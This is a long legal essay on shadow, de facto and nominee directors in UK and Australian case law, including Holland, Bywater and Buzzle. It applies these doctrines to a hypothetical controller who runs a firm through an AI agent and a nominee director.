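Moore thinks the court in *Deverell* gave too little weight to the words "accustomed to act", and that the cases are still inconsistent on how much control a claimant must prove. In *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005), Lewison J said the policy of the definition was to catch a person who "effectively controls the activities of a company", which requires more than real influence. But he accepted that controlling a governing majority of the board would be enough.

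### Two men behind a nominee

*Instant Access* shows how control of a company can be proved when the official directors are stand-ins. The company earned commissions on homes that its members bought, mostly as investments. After it failed, its liquidators claimed that two men had been running it: a former director who had moved to Spain, and Bradley Rosser, who had the title of vice chairman. For most of the period, the formal board consisted of Maria Gifford, an accountant with no real business experience, and Lumley, a company acting as a nominee director.

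The man behind Lumley testified that Lumley acted "on the instructions" of both men. The chief operating officer accepted under cross-examination that Rosser was "effectively CEO" and that everyone did what he said. A note on Gifford's computer recorded that Rosser "had final say on all agreements/contracts". Rosser played down his role, but Morgan preferred the other evidence and concluded that both men had been shadow directors for at least some of the company's activities. Gifford had not always done as they wished, which might have been a serious obstacle to that finding under *Hydrodam*.

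Morgan added that a general finding of influence does not make someone answerable for every contract the company signed. After finding that the men were shadow directors, he still had to ask whether the board had followed their instructions on each decision the liquidators challenged.

Much of this evidence came from people who had taken the orders or watched others take them. If an AI agent had taken them, there would be fewer such witnesses. But there might be a complete log of prompt edits and orders, which would be better evidence because it would record both the communication and its consequence, with times. The liquidators would still have to connect the account that made the edits to a person.

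### Powerful suppliers and lenders

*Buzzle Operations v Apple* shows the other limit of the concept. William Fry's *Shadow Directors* (2012) explains that six retailers of Apple products merged in 2000 to form Buzzle. Apple advised on the merger's structure and the new company's financial systems. It also supplied stock on credit and took a charge over Buzzle's assets, which gave it a claim on them if Buzzle didn't pay. By November, Buzzle was insolvent but still trading. According to the law firm Lavan, Apple appointed receivers in March 2001, and Buzzle's liquidators later sued Apple and its finance director, James Likidis, as shadow directors.

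The liquidators lost to Apple at trial and again in the New South Wales Court of Appeal in 2011, although their case had seemed good. Australia's definition of a shadow director is wider than Britain's, since it covers a person's "instructions or wishes", and the Law Society of Scotland notes that both sides accepted that Buzzle's directors generally heeded Apple's advice.

Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed* reports the appeal court's view that a creditor with a genuine interest of its own does not become a shadow director merely because the board, wanting to avoid its wrath, follows its advice. The "vital factor" is the potential to control the company, but a claimant must show "something more" than a position of control. The court looks at all the facts to see whether the person used that power. A commentary on Mondaq explains that if directors decide that complying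 with an outsider is in the company's best interests, the decision is still theirs. Lewison J had taken a similar view in *Ultraframe*, accepting that a lender may "keep a close eye on what is done with his money" and that a customer with enough buying power may dictate conditions to a supplier.

A business that supplies or hosts an AI model is in much the same position as Apple. It can set prices, forbid some uses and cut off a customer that has no realistic alternative. *Buzzle* suggests that the provider is not a particular firm's shadow director if it offers everyone the same terms and takes no part in choosing that firm's suppliers. A court might find the "something more" if the provider altered one customer's agent so that it bought from the provider's affiliate, and the customer's directors kept approving the orders.

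But the comparison with Apple is imperfect, because Apple's conditions went to directors who could consider whether accepting them was good for Buzzle. A model provider's training shapes the agent that would make that judgment, so the agent may not recognise the provider's preference as an outsider's demand. That makes it harder to say that the board made its own decision, unless a human director really examined the agent's proposal.

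### What a shadow director owes

CMS notes that a court can disqualify shadow directors and can order them to contribute to an insolvent company's assets for wrongful trading, which roughly means continuing to trade when there was no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvency. Moore adds that a shadow director must declare an interest in the company's existing transactions. R would therefore have to disclose an interest in a supplier that had a contract with the firm.

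Courts have found it harder to decide whether shadow directors also owe fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that stop directors from putting their own interests ahead of the company's. In *Ultraframe*, Lewison J held that indirect influence alone would not usually create these duties. He thought the case against imposing them was even stronger if the shadow director had pursued his own interests throughout. Awkwardly, this means a shadow director who never tried to serve the company may owe it less loyalty than one who did.

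Newey J disagreed in *Vivendi v Richards* (2013). He said that a shadow director will typically owe fiduciary duties at least in relation to the instructions he gives the board, because one can reasonably expect him to give them in the company's interests. Murray Richards was a consultant who had promised to serve a company called Centenary faithfully, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Brown (2014), in *Vivendi SA v Richards [2013] EWHC 3006 (Ch)*, explains that Vivendi had acquired the right to sue from Centenary's liquidators. Vivendi claimed that Richards and Stephen Bloch, a formally appointed director, had caused Centenary to make nine payments of over £10 million.

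Parliament strengthened shadow directors' duties in 2015. Under the old section 170(5), directors' general duties applied to shadow directors only as far as the judge-made rules did. The new wording applies them "where and to the extent that they are capable of so applying", which Moore takes to mean in most circumstances. Morgan, considering events before the change, preferred to ask whether the individual had assumed fiduciary duties to the company, regardless of the label.

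Moore thinks that approach leaves a gap because it does not settle whether becoming a shadow director counts as assuming anything. Moore would add a Canadian test based on the power and discretion a person holds over the company. That test would suit a claim against R, who has been careful not to promise the firm anything.

### When an AI agent takes the instructions

Section 251 depends on what a company's directors do, and an AI agent cannot be a director. The section therefore applies only if someone else holds that office and acts in line with the hidden controller's instructions, even if only by signing papers. R's nominee does this where local law requires a human director. R edits the prompt, the agent prepares an order, and the nominee signs it, perhaps without having heard of R.

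R could argue that the instructions went to software, not to the board. *Hydrodam* gives this some support because Millett J required proof that the defendant "directed those directors how to act". But the statute does not say that directions must go straight to the directors, and *Deverell* does not require the directors to understand that they are receiving any. In *Instant Access*, the nominee said that when the former director was away, anything he wanted "would have come through" Rosser or possibly Gifford. Instructions relayed in this way can still count as instructions. Lumley, however, knew whose wishes it was carrying out, so a nominee who knows nothing of R would be a new case.

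The definition fits less well when the agent pays a supplier without asking for a signature, because the directors have done nothing. Lewison J faced a smaller version of this problem in *Ultraframe*. He reasoned that an inactive director should not save a shadow director who really controls the company, but he was explaining why control of a governing majority was enough. Extending his reasoning to an entirely passive board would be a considerable step. Delaware's proposed AIC would have an AI manager and no board, so a state that wanted a similar rule would have to write it in terms of the manager.

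A system prompt fits the definition more easily. Morritt LJ said that a direction can consist of words or conduct, and a line telling an agent which supplier to use is plainly a direction in words. It should not matter that the agent weighs the line against its other goals before complying, since *Deverell* does not require mechanical obedience. Tampering with data fits less clearly. Someone who deletes rival quotes from the agent's price list has influenced the choice by conduct, but this is closer to deceiving a board than instructing it, so a fraud claim might be more suitable.

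It is also unclear whether a single instruction can establish a habit. Suppose R writes one line, "buy from this supplier whenever it has stock", and the agent obeys it ten thousand times. R's lawyer could argue that a company which adopts a policy at an outsider's suggestion has made one decision, and that its later purchases only carry it out. A claimant would reply that the statutory test is how directors habitually act, not how many messages they receive. The agent also receives its system prompt again with each new task, so technically the instruction is repeated each time.

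Both arguments are reasonable, and the best test may be whether the author of the instruction can still remove it. If R has editing rights, leaving the instruction in place is a continuing choice. If R has given them up, only the company can change the policy, so it looks more like the company's own. Timing also matters because Lewison J held in *Ultraframe* that a finding of shadow directorship does not retrospectively invalidate transactions made before the board became accustomed to obey. A human board that meets monthly might take a year to form that habit, while an agent preparing hundreds of orders a day for a nominee to sign could establish it within a week.

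### R as a shadow director

For this test, suppose that R's firm is a British company with the nominee as its only director. A claimant would have a strong case in the instruction variant. Most mornings R tells the agent which suppliers to use, and the nominee signs the resulting orders. R also has the final say on large payments, much as Rosser did on contracts. R might call the monthly fees consultancy payments and claim the exception for professional advice, but choosing suppliers and approving invoices are management. The main uncertainty is whether a court would accept that the nominee is acting on R's instructions when the nominee knows only the agent.

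The outside contractor who wrote the agent's goals is less likely to be a shadow director. Those goals are ordinary, and the contractor was doing a technical job for a client. Even if a court did not regard that work as professional advice, the contractor has no continuing influence over the firm's affairs.

In the design variant, a claimant could prove a communication and its consequence, because R wrote the preference for a certain supplier into the goals and the firm has bought from that supplier ever since. But R wrote the goals before the firm opened, when it had no established practices, and cannot change them now. R resembles a founder who drafts a company's constitution and leaves. The consulting fees are not directions, but they show that R benefits from the arrangement, which gives investigators a reason to look further.

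In *Vivendi*, Newey J also tied a shadow director's duty of loyalty to the moment of instructing the board. R gave the only instruction before any board could have become accustomed to obeying, so R was probably not yet a shadow director. Even if a court later accepted ten thousand purchases as a habit of obeying, it might find that R owed the firm no duty when giving that instruction.

*Buzzle* is the claimant's main obstacle in the reserve variant, because R could control the firm but has never edited the prompt or refused a payment. The claimant's best reply is that the $50,000 limit affects the firm every day, since the agent keeps each order below it. A bank's payment cap could have the same effect without making the bank a director. But R has lent the firm nothing and sells it nothing, so R lacks the genuine commercial interest that helped Apple. A court would want to know why a trading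 firm gave a stranger a veto. If an email showed that R had demanded the rule, the claimant could present the limit as an instruction that the firm follows with every order. Without such evidence, the claim would probably fail.

### Whether the AI could be the shadow director

Boards now take advice from AI systems, so the same definition also raises the reverse question of whether an AI could be a shadow director. In May 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales announced that a bot called Alice Ing would advise its board, and described it as "the world's smartest Board Advisor". Chief Justice Bell considered in his 2026 lecture whether such a bot could qualify if the directors came to follow it.

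Bell concluded that a bot cannot be a shadow director in Australia, because no statute there counts it as a "person". But Morritt LJ had said the purpose is to identify whoever has "real influence" over a company, and Bell wondered why a bot with that much influence should escape the standards that apply to directors. Applying those standards to a bot would, however, raise the question of how to hold it to account.

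Bell then asked whether the AI's provider, the company using it, or both should be liable instead, and left the question open. He also raised the possibility that a provider could be liable as an accessory to a director's breach of duty. This would first require proof that a director had broken a duty, but not that the board habitually obeyed the provider. If the provider were based abroad, the parties might also dispute which country's courts should hear the claim.

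Australian law may put more pressure on the nominee. Directors there may delegate their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", and the law can excuse them for a delegate's mistakes if they had good reason to trust the delegate. Bell points out that an AI is not a person for this purpose either, so a director who hands decisions directly to one does not get that protection. A nominee who let R's agent run the firm could therefore face a claim alone, and a nominee who knew who R was would have a strong incentive to tell the liquidator.

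## De facto directors: Holland and the companies run by another company

British law recognises shadow directors, who work through an obedient board, and de facto directors, who do a director's work without a valid appointment. A claimant can prove that someone is a de facto director without showing that a board obeyed them, so the category might cover someone who steers a company through software. De facto directors also face some claims that shadow directors do not. For example, they count as "officers" under section 212 of the Insolvency Act 1986, so a court can order them to repay money they misapplied if the company fails.

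HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, relied on section 212 when it sued Michael Holland over the debts of 42 companies. Their only appointed director was another company, which he ran. In *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010), five UK Supreme Court judges considered whether he had nevertheless been a de facto director of all 42.

### The 42 Paycheck companies

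Holland and his wife Linda ran a business that handled tax and paperwork for contractors, mainly in information technology. Each contractor became an employee and shareholder of a company, which paid a small salary and a regular dividend. A company with annual profits below £300,000 qualified for a lower rate of corporation tax. To stay under that limit, the Hollands adopted a new structure in 1999 that eventually divided the contractors among 42 companies, about 50 to each.

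Each company's sole director was Paycheck Directors, whose own directors were the Hollands, an arrangement that was lawful at the time. Accounting software did much of the routine work. It calculated each dividend from the contractors' timesheets, then generated a document that purported to be the minutes of a directors' meeting, with a copy of Holland's signature on behalf of Paycheck Directors. That document was the only authority for the payment.

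The tax plan was flawed because Holland had set up the trust that held the voting share in every company, so tax law treated him as controlling them all and made them share a single £300,000 limit. The companies therefore owed tax at the higher rate, but had set aside only enough for the lower one before paying dividends. On 18 August 2004 a senior barrister told Holland that the companies would ultimately lose a dispute with HMRC over this. The companies kept paying dividends until 13 October and went into administration, an insolvency procedure, owing about £3.5 million in tax to HMRC, their only creditor.

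HMRC sought more than £3.5 million from the Hollands. The UK Supreme Court's press summary puts the claim at over £13 million, but only the full judgment is authoritative. The trial judge dismissed the claim against Linda Holland and found that her husband was a de facto director of all 42 companies. He held Mr Holland liable only for dividends paid from 23 August 2004, and limited the award to the tax lost in that period, about £144,000. The Court of Appeal decided that Mr Holland was not a de facto director, and the Supreme Court agreed by three votes to two.

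### The majority and the dissenters

Lord Hope, in the majority, began from the rule that a company is legally separate from the people who run it. HMRC had not alleged that Paycheck Directors was a façade, or that Holland had exceeded his authority as its director. When the judges asked HMRC's barrister what Holland had done outside that role, he could only reply that Holland did everything. Lord Hope thought this was not enough. He held that if someone acts entirely within their duties as a director of the corporate director, the law must attribute the acts to that role. A test based on who was the company's "guiding spirit" would leave people in Holland's position unsure what they could safely do.

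Lord Collins added that for almost 150 years English judges had used "de facto director" only for people whose appointment was defective or had ended. In the 1980s they began applying it to people who had never been appointed. Treating Holland as a de facto director would make the person behind every sole corporate director one too, and Lord Collins thought only Parliament should make that change. Lord Saville agreed with both Lord Hope and Lord Collins.

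Lord Walker, dissenting, called the majority's argument about Holland's role "the most arid formalism". He thought Holland had acted as a director because he had founded the business, made every important decision and seen that it was carried out. He also thought that *Hydrodam*, the case on which Holland's lawyers relied most, was very different because the defendants there were two members of a parent company's board of about eight, whereas Holland had acted alone. Lord Walker feared that the ruling would help "risk-averse individuals" use artificial structures to avoid responsibility to an insolvent company's creditors.

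Lord Clarke saw no reason why a person could not act in two capacities at once. He imagined that Linda Holland had been the only director of Paycheck Directors and had paid the dividends on her husband's instructions without thinking about it herself. In that case, he said, Mr Holland would surely have been a de facto director of the 42 companies. If that is right, the majority's rule gives more protection to someone who becomes a director of the intermediate company than to someone who controls it from outside.

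The dissenters gave the more realistic account of who ran the companies, and the majority hardly disputed it. Lord Saville, in the majority, accepted that Holland was the "guiding mind" behind Paycheck Directors and had decided to pay the dividends. The judges disagreed about whether making those decisions was enough to give Holland a director's duties when another legal person already held the office.

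### Corporate directors today

A company could not adopt Holland's structure now, because section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one human director. The section took effect in October 2008, and existing companies with only corporate directors had until October 2010 to comply. But the Law Society of Scotland's *Corporate directors* explains that a company with one human director may still have any number of corporate ones, including foreign companies.

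Section 156A, the stricter rule that every director must be human, is not yet in force. Section 156B lets ministers make exceptions to it, and section 156C would remove existing corporate directors 12 months after section 156A takes effect. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* brought only section 156B into force, on 4 March 2024. According to Mondaq's *Directors and ECCTA 2023*, a guide published in 2026, the government has not yet set a date for the restrictions.

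Section 156C covers corporate directors that carry on after losing office. According to *Existing director who is not a natural person* (2024), automatic removal would not affect their liability if they go on purporting to act as directors or become shadow directors. Even so, the full ban would do little about AI, because an agent can do the work of Paycheck Directors without holding office.

### When an AI takes the corporate director's place

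In *Holland*, the Paycheck accounting software calculated each dividend and produced the minutes, but none of the judges suggested that it had decided to pay the dividends. Lord Clarke said that each payment merely implemented a scheme Holland had already devised. The software only applied a formula, whereas the agent in R's firm finds suppliers and negotiates prices. R can therefore argue more plausibly than Holland could have that the machine made the decisions.

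The majority's reasoning gives that argument little support, because it depended on Paycheck Directors being a legal person that held the office of director and owed the duties of that office. Lord Hope said that creditors' protection lay in the remedies for breach of those duties. HMRC could at least have sued Paycheck Directors, whatever it would have recovered. An AI agent has no separate legal personality, owes no duties and cannot be sued, so if a court attributed R's decisions to the agent, there might be nobody to hold liable for them. The dissenters' approach, which looks at what the individual did, is therefore stronger when the intermediary is an AI.

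R could try to recover Holland's protection by becoming the director of a company that was itself a director of the trading firm, and instructing the agent only in that role. The majority's reasoning would then help R, but R's name would appear on the intermediate company's register unless R chose a country that keeps directors' names private. Acting through the LLC that owns the firm would not give R the same protection, because the LLC is not a director of the firm.

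In the High Court case *Aston Risk Management v Jones* (2023), the defendant, a director of a parent company, had made decisions for its subsidiary, which had two human directors of its own. He said he had acted only as a director of the parent. Macfarlanes' *A director if not by name* reports that the court held him to be a de facto director of the subsidiary because he had become so involved in its affairs.

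A statute could also revive the majority's argument. Delaware's draft bill counts an AI manager as a "person" for some purposes, so R could argue under it that someone already held the office, even though the AI would have no money to compensate a creditor.

### The working test

British judges now usually start from the guidance that Arden LJ gave in *Smithton v Naggar* (2014). According to the High Court's judgment in *Smithton Ltd v Naggar* (2013), Guy Naggar chaired the parent company of a broker that sold contracts for difference, which are bets on share prices. When the group collapsed in July 2008, two companies linked to Naggar defaulted on their contracts, and the broker claimed losses of about £4.7 million from him personally. The trial judge found that he was neither a de facto nor a shadow director of the broker. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2014), a blog post from the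 day of the appeal judgment, reports that the Court of Appeal saw no basis for setting those findings aside.

The *Aston Risk* judgment, published by The National Archives, quotes Arden LJ's guidance in full. Under that guidance, a court decides objectively whether the person was part of the company's system of governance and assumed the status and functions of a director, so it is no defence that he honestly believed he was not acting as one. The judge must work out how the company was governed, what the person did and in what capacity, then consider everything together. A single act can be enough only in an exceptional case, but the person need not have been involved in every part of the business.

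No single fact is decisive. These are the main indicators in *Smithton* and the earlier cases that the judges reviewed in *Holland*:

- The company presented the person as a director, or outsiders believed the person was one.
- The person used a director's title, although what the person did matters more.
- The person had the information a director would need, such as management accounts.
- The person made major decisions or performed functions that only a director could properly perform.
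- The person directed the company alone, or on an equal footing with its true directors.

Some judges also ask whether the person was a "nerve centre" from which the company's activities radiated. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2022) describes a judge's remark that this question may sometimes be more helpful than asking about the governing structure. The question suits an AI-run firm, which may have no board meetings or departments but has a traceable flow of instructions. Titles and public appearances are much less useful, since a hidden controller will avoid both.

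In a judgment of 28 August 2026, Fancourt J applied these tests to a man who worked behind a nominee. Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On And On Consultants* reports that the registered director of a property company managed construction and otherwise signed what he was given. The defendant decided which creditors to pay, instructed solicitors and eventually directed the company into liquidation, while taking money out through a consultancy in his wife's name. The judge found him to be both a shadow director and a de facto director, and assessed damages for the company's increased losses at over £900,000.

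This is the closest of these cases to R's firm, but the court heard only one side. It had barred the defendants from defending the claim because they had failed to disclose evidence, so only the judge questioned the witnesses. The defendant was also working for an offshore businessman, so the person who makes a company's decisions may be acting for someone else.

### A company with no director

If R dismissed the nominee and left a British firm entirely to the AI agent, the firm would break section 155, but it would still exist and could run up debts. It would have no valid director, because the agent cannot be one, and no shadow director, because there would be no directors to instruct.

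De facto directorship can fill this gap because it depends on the conduct of whoever does the work. In *Re Richborough Furniture* (1996), one of the cases Lord Hope reviewed, the judge wanted clear evidence that the defendant had either directed the company alone or acted on an equal footing with its true directors. If there are no true directors, a claimant can meet that standard by showing that R alone directed the company.

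In *Mahony v East Holyford Mining* (1875), three men ran a mining company and signed its cheques without having been properly appointed. The House of Lords treated them as de facto directors and protected the bank that had honoured the cheques. The case did not concern the men's own liability, but it shows that people can become de facto directors of a company that never validly appointed any.

However, a vacancy does not by itself make anyone a director. Lord Hope wrote in *Holland* that a company "can act only through human beings", a safe assumption in 2010. If an AI agent now makes all of a company's decisions, a claimant could cite that sentence to argue that some human must be responsible for them. But it gives a court no way to choose among the person who wrote the agent's goals, the person who pays for its server and the person who could switch it off. A claimant still has to show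 that one of them did a director's work.

### R's approvals and R's goals

R's payment approvals would probably not be enough on their own to make R a de facto director. Arden LJ said that a purely negative role of giving permission would not usually make someone a director. Approving directors' decisions generally does not do so either, because the person who approves them is not making them. Such arrangements are common in business. In *Smithton*, for example, the chairman of the broker's board had agreed that it would not make capital commitments above £20,000 without the parent company's consent.

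But Arden LJ's reasoning assumes that a director has made a decision for someone else to approve. In R's firm, the agent proposes payments and the nominee signs whatever the agent prepares, so R's approval may be the only decision a human makes about a payment. R could reply that the agent has already chosen the supplier and the price, and that R merely checks large payments as a lender might. That would be a reasonable defence if R did nothing else.

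In the instruction variant, R also tells the agent most mornings which suppliers to use and what to offer them. Together, these acts look like running the business, and a court would probably find R to be a de facto director. In *Aston Risk*, the claimant likewise relied on the defendant's power to approve and veto payments as one part of a much wider role.

R's best defence would be the consulting fees. The defendant in *Richborough* was a consultant who negotiated with creditors and did some of a finance director's work. He escaped because the judge gave him the benefit of the doubt about the capacity in which he had acted. R would need to show real consultancy work to get the same benefit of the doubt.

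The reserve variant is much weaker for a claimant, because R could rewrite the prompt or refuse a payment but has never done either. In *Secretary of State v Hall* (2006), the defendant owned and controlled a company's corporate director and was the corporate director's only director, but had done nothing to run the company. The judge rejected the government's argument that having the power to act as a director was enough to make him a de facto director. The agent keeps its orders below $50,000, which shows that R's veto affects the firm, but R did nothing to impose that limit. If R had demanded it, that would be an act, though probably a single one.

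A claimant would also struggle in the design variant, in which R wrote the goals before the firm opened and has done nothing since. Lord Clarke's reasoning offers some help, because he treated later payments as carrying out an earlier decision. The agent's purchases from R's favoured supplier could then count as R's decisions. But Lord Clarke was dissenting, and Holland, unlike R, had stayed in charge and chosen to continue the dividends after hearing the barrister's advice. Arden LJ allowed courts to consider acts outside the period in dispute, but only as evidence of whether the person was a director during it.

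A claimant could also sue this version of R under section 212. Besides officers, the section covers anyone who took part in the "promotion, formation or management" of the company, and writing the goals of an AI-run firm before it opens could well be part of its formation. This would avoid the argument over whether R was a director. But Lord Collins pointed out that section 212 is a procedure and creates no duties, so the claimant would still have to show that R owed the firm a duty when writing those goals and broke it.

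## Nominee directors: the Bywater tax case

A claimant can also start by showing that the person named on the register decides nothing. The most detailed example is the High Court of Australia's *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), a dispute over four foreign companies that an accountant in Sydney secretly ran.

### Selling a name

Appointing a nominee director is often lawful. An investor with a large stake may put a colleague on the board, and a foreign owner may hire a local resident to meet a resident-director requirement like Australia's or India's. A nominee may listen to whoever arranged the appointment, but still has a director's duties and must not follow orders blindly.

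The abuse begins when the nominee sells only a name and a signature, and someone else makes the decisions. Residents of Sark, a small Channel Island, once did this so often that people called the trade the "Sark Lark". In 2012 the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists investigated a few nominees who held thousands of directorships between them. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year and has 1,000 directorships can give each company only two hours a year, so other people are probably running the companies.

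### The accountant and the man in Neuchâtel

In the years up to 2007, Chemical Trustee, Derrin, Bywater and Hua Wang Bank made large profits by trading shares on the Australian stock exchange. Chemical Trustee and Derrin were British companies, Bywater was from the Bahamas and Hua Wang Bank was from Samoa. Peter Borgas, who sold company services from Neuchâtel in Switzerland, was a director of the first three alongside members of his family. Hua Wang Bank got its directors from a similar business in Samoa.

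Australia taxes a foreign company on its worldwide income if the company does business in Australia and has its "central management and control" there. The Commissioner of Taxation argued that all four companies met this test because Vanda Gould, the Sydney accountant, made their decisions. *Corporate tax residency after Bywater Investments* (2017) puts the tax in dispute at about $14 million and mentions press reports of related audits worth more than $300 million.

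On paper, Gould neither owned nor ran Chemical Trustee. A London accounting firm's nominee company held its shares for JA Investments, a Cayman Islands company whose only recorded shareholder and director was Borgas. Borgas swore that he owned JA Investments and made all of Chemical Trustee's decisions in Neuchâtel, with Gould as a trusted adviser. Borgas had signed a letter for almost every transaction, and a stockbroker who spoke to him three or four times a week thought he was an astute investor.

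### How the Commissioner proved who decided

Perram J, the trial judge, set out the evidence in the Federal Court of Australia's *Hua Wang Bank Berhad v Commissioner of Taxation* (2014). The most direct proof was in documents from the Cayman Islands. Gould was the "Appointor" under JA Investments' articles, which gave him the sole right to nominate new members, who could then appoint and remove directors. In a 2005 deed, another company declared that it held the shares in JA Investments for Gould and would deal with them as he directed.

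Borgas first explained Gould's role as estate planning, but the next day he denied that Gould had ever been the Appointor. Gould cancelled the nominee agreement and Borgas arranged to take over the share himself about a week after the tax office began collecting information in early 2009, and this timing also counted against Borgas.

The payments also indicated that Gould, rather than Borgas, controlled Chemical Trustee. The company had moved more than $60 million in loans and transfers, mostly to people and companies close to Gould. It also funded an account from which Gould and his wife drew money with debit cards. Borgas had authorised the payments into that account as "management fees" and did not know the cards existed. He testified that Vita Life Sciences was not worth investing in, yet he had signed 16 transfers to invest about $6 million in it. Gould was its chairman for much of that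 time.

In some of his letters, Borgas also failed to act like an owner. He once ordered a broker to sell three million shares and said he had no idea of their price. He apologised to Gould for placing an order on the wrong company's notepaper. Someone at the London accountants wrote "confirmed by client" on an instruction that Borgas had already signed as the client, as if the client were someone else. In 2001 Borgas admitted to the accountants that he had "lost the plot" on a deal and was following instructions from "our mutual client". Perram J called that remark "devastating" and said the letter alone would have persuaded him that the companies were Gould's.

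Borgas also knew too little about his own lawsuit. He claimed to own Hua Wang Bank through JA Investments, but did not know that its directors had already testified. When the judge asked who was arranging his flight home, he said Gould's office was.

Perram J found some of the Commissioner's evidence weak. Gould handled stock exchange compliance, but that proved little because an adviser might well do the same. The minutes of Chemical Trustee's meetings recorded only formalities, which the judge thought was equivocal by itself. He also admitted that the evidence of one witness, a Malaysian investment adviser who recalled taking instructions from Borgas by phone, did not fit neatly with his findings. He concluded that Gould had probably coached Borgas for those calls, because the alternative was that Gould had let a man with no stake in the money invest it for him.

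The Commissioner had an advantage that a creditor suing R would lack. In an Australian tax appeal, the company has to prove that the assessment is wrong, so any doubt about who was in control would have counted against Gould's companies. In fact, Perram J found the case against them overwhelming. The result made the companies liable for tax but did not decide whether Gould owed their creditors anything.

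### Taking advice and taking orders

The companies argued before the High Court of Australia that only a company's official organs can manage it. They accepted exceptions for an outsider who has a legal right to compel the directors and for one who bypasses them altogether. They said control stayed in Switzerland because Gould had no such right and his decisions passed through Borgas.

All five judges dismissed the appeals. Four of them, in a joint judgment, saw no logical difference between an outsider who ignores the board and one whose board meets only to pretend to decide. Control normally lies where the directors meet, but not if they act as a "puppet or cypher".

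The judges contrasted this with *Esquire Nominees*, a 1970s Australian case about a trust company on Norfolk Island. Its directors carried out a tax scheme that accountants in mainland Australia had planned in detail, but they did so because they accepted that it would benefit the trust's beneficiaries. The trial judge believed they would have refused an instruction they considered improper or inadvisable. The Norfolk Island directors had taken advice, whereas Gould's directors carried out decisions he had already made. The joint judgment adds that they too would have given up their power if they had been ready to follow the accountants whether or not it was good for the company.

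Hua Wang Bank also argued that its business was so simple, and each transaction so plainly in its interest, that its directors could do their job without explicit thought. The judges rejected this because the bank had traded, taken deposits and made loans for years, and Gould had made every important decision. The bank's directors knew nothing about the borrowers and did not care whether they would repay.

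The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes Rev 1* (2006), which lawyers call *Wood v Holden*. Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell a chain of greetings-card shops, and their advisers at Price Waterhouse devised a tax plan that needed a company resident outside Britain. A British Virgin Islands company owned by the Woods' family trusts bought a dormant Dutch company called Eulalia. Within a week it sold Eulalia just under half of the shares in the card business for £23.7 million, and three months later Eulalia sold them on for £30.8 million. If Eulalia was resident in Britain, the Woods owed more than £12 million in tax.

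Eulalia's only managing director was a trust company owned by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Price Waterhouse supplied the agreement to buy the shares, and two people from ABN AMRO signed it. The Woods won. According to TaxationWeb's *company residence central management and control*, the judges reasoned that nobody had bypassed Eulalia's directors and that the directors had not stood aside, because they had accepted the agreement and their representatives had signed it.

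It is hard to see much independent judgement in that. Murray argues in *Degree of Influence* that *Wood v Holden* was wrongly decided and that advisers should not use its facts to gauge how much influence is safe. The Australian judges were milder in their criticism, noting that Eulalia had little to do except buy one block of shares and hold it. But they said that if *Wood v Holden* means a board can keep control by carrying out orders without considering them, courts should not follow it.

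TaxationWeb also asks whether *Wood v Holden* implicitly overturned *Deverell*, the leading case on shadow directors. It probably didn't. A board that retains the final decision is managing the company, but if it habitually follows an outsider, that outsider could still be a shadow director.

The companies in *Bywater* complained that a test based on what directors really thought would be uncertain and lead to more lawsuits. In the joint judgment, the judges replied that there is little uncertainty about how independent judgement differs from rubber-stamping. That is true of Borgas, but the judges also conceded that harder cases may arise, and Eulalia looks like one of them.

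### Directors who did not look

A director who takes no orders can also fail to decide anything, by not paying attention. Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund was a Cayman Islands hedge fund. According to Collas Crill's *Cayman Islands Court of Appeal untangles directors in the case of Weavering* (2015), the fund's reported net asset value multiplied more than 19 times between 2005 and 2008 while it was making heavy losses. The Hedge Fund Journal's *A New Chapter in Directors’ Liability* (2015) explains that the fund's biggest trading position was fictitious, and that the fund's own manager controlled the other party to the trade.

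The liquidators sued the two independent directors, Stefan Peterson and Hans Ekstrom. According to Mondaq's *Weavering Appeal Court Judgment Clears Directors Of Wilful Default*, the liquidators argued that the directors should have noticed by November 2008 at the latest that much of the portfolio consisted of swaps with a related fund. In 2011 the trial judge found wilful neglect and ordered the directors to pay $111 million.

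The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal set that order aside in February 2015. Conventus Law (2015) reports that the appeal judges considered the directors negligent but accepted that they had believed they were doing their duty. The fund's constitution protected directors from liability for anything short of "wilful neglect or default", so they did not have to pay. R's nominee could ask for a similar clause. A nominee who carelessly signs whatever the agent prepares, believing that the software has checked everything, may then not be liable to the company.

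### Making nominees name someone

Singapore's Companies Act requires nominee directors to tell the company who is behind them. It treats directors as nominees if they are accustomed, or under any obligation, to follow another person's directions, instructions or wishes. Since 2025 the company has also had to report the director's nominee status and the other person's identity to the state's business registry. The registry makes the nominee status public but reveals the other person's identity only to public agencies.

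Under the rule, Borgas would have had to name Gould or break the law. R's nominee might be able to comply without exposing R. If the nominee takes work only from the agent and has never heard of R, they could probably answer honestly by naming the LLC that arranged the appointment. The rule is more useful against a nominee who does know R, because a false or missing entry is easier to prove than that the nominee obeyed R for years.

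### When an AI writes the minutes

Gould and Borgas needed hundreds of letters to create a false paper trail, and even then Chemical Trustee's minutes recorded no substantive decisions. An AI agent could write convincing minutes for every order, even orders that R had dictated, comparing suppliers and giving a reason for the choice. A well-reasoned record therefore proves less about an AI than about a human board.

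Other kinds of evidence from *Bywater* carry over better, as the table shows.

| Evidence about Borgas | Equivalent in R's firm | Value against R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He admitted that he had lost the plot | The agent can always produce a plausible reason | Much weaker |
| His instructions needed the client's confirmation | Large payments wait for approval from R's account | As strong, if investigators can link the account to R |
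| He apologised to Gould for a mistake | The agent reports its errors to R's account | As strong, if the firm keeps complete logs |
| Gould spent the company's money | R receives monthly consulting fees | As strong |
| He could not explain the business | The nominee cannot explain the choice of suppliers | Strong against the nominee, but the agent can explain it |
| He knew little about his own lawsuit | The nominee does not know who instructs the firm's lawyers | As strong |

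The third column depends on R being careless, as Gould was. Borgas usually called Gould "the consultant" in his letters, and R is listed the same way in the firm's accounts. One label means little by itself, but Perram J could read it alongside the approvals and the payments.

### Running the decision again without R

In *Esquire Nominees*, the trial judge had to infer what the directors would have done if given an improper instruction. An investigator may be able to test an AI agent by giving it such an instruction and seeing what it does.

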